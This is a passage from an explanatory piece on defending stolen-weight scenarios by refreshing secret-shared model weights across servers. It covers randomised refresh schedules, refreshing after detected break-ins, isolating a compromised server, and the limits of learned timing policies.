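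A compromise is to vary the epoch within limits. Van Dijk and colleagues found in experiments that a fixed wait followed by a random one worked better for the defender than a purely random wait. If the company chose each epoch at random between five and nine days, a thief couldn't predict the exact time of the next refresh, and the risk from random break-ins would rise by less than 3%.

The company could also refresh only when it suspects a break-in. This saves work, but it leaves the shares unchanged after any theft that nobody notices. Suppose there are three servers, with t = 1 and the original break-in rate, and the company notices half of the break-ins at once and never notices the rest. Refreshing only after noticed break-ins gives a 67% risk over three years. Refreshing weekly instead lowers the risk to 4%, and adding an extra refresh after each noticed break-in lowers it to about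 2%.

Many companies learn of a break-in from somebody else. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the victims discovered the break-in themselves in 52% of cases, an outside organisation told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in 14%. A thief who has stolen weights has no reason to announce it before rebuilding the model.

The company also has to cut the intruder off before an extra refresh. If it refreshes the shares while the intruder is still in server 1, the intruder gets a new share and learns that the company suspects something. With Shamir or replicated sharing, the other two servers can cut off server 1 and refresh without it, which makes the stolen share useless at once. The company then rebuilds server 1 and restores its share under new keys. Until then, the weights depend on both remaining servers, and the failure of either would stop the service.

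The BRICKSTORM cases suggest a second refresh after the investigation, since the intruder may have had other footholds that the company found only later. With seeds, this uses few resources. But if every alarm leads to a refresh, an attacker can wear out the disks or interrupt the service by causing false alarms. The company can limit the number of extra refreshes per day, as long as the scheduled ones continue.

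Some defenders might let software choose the timing. *QFlip* (2019) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to decide when to move in the one-server game. Such a program needs feedback on whether the attacker had control. A share refresh provides none, because it looks the same whether or not a thief holds an old share, so the company has to get this feedback by inspecting the servers when it cleans them.
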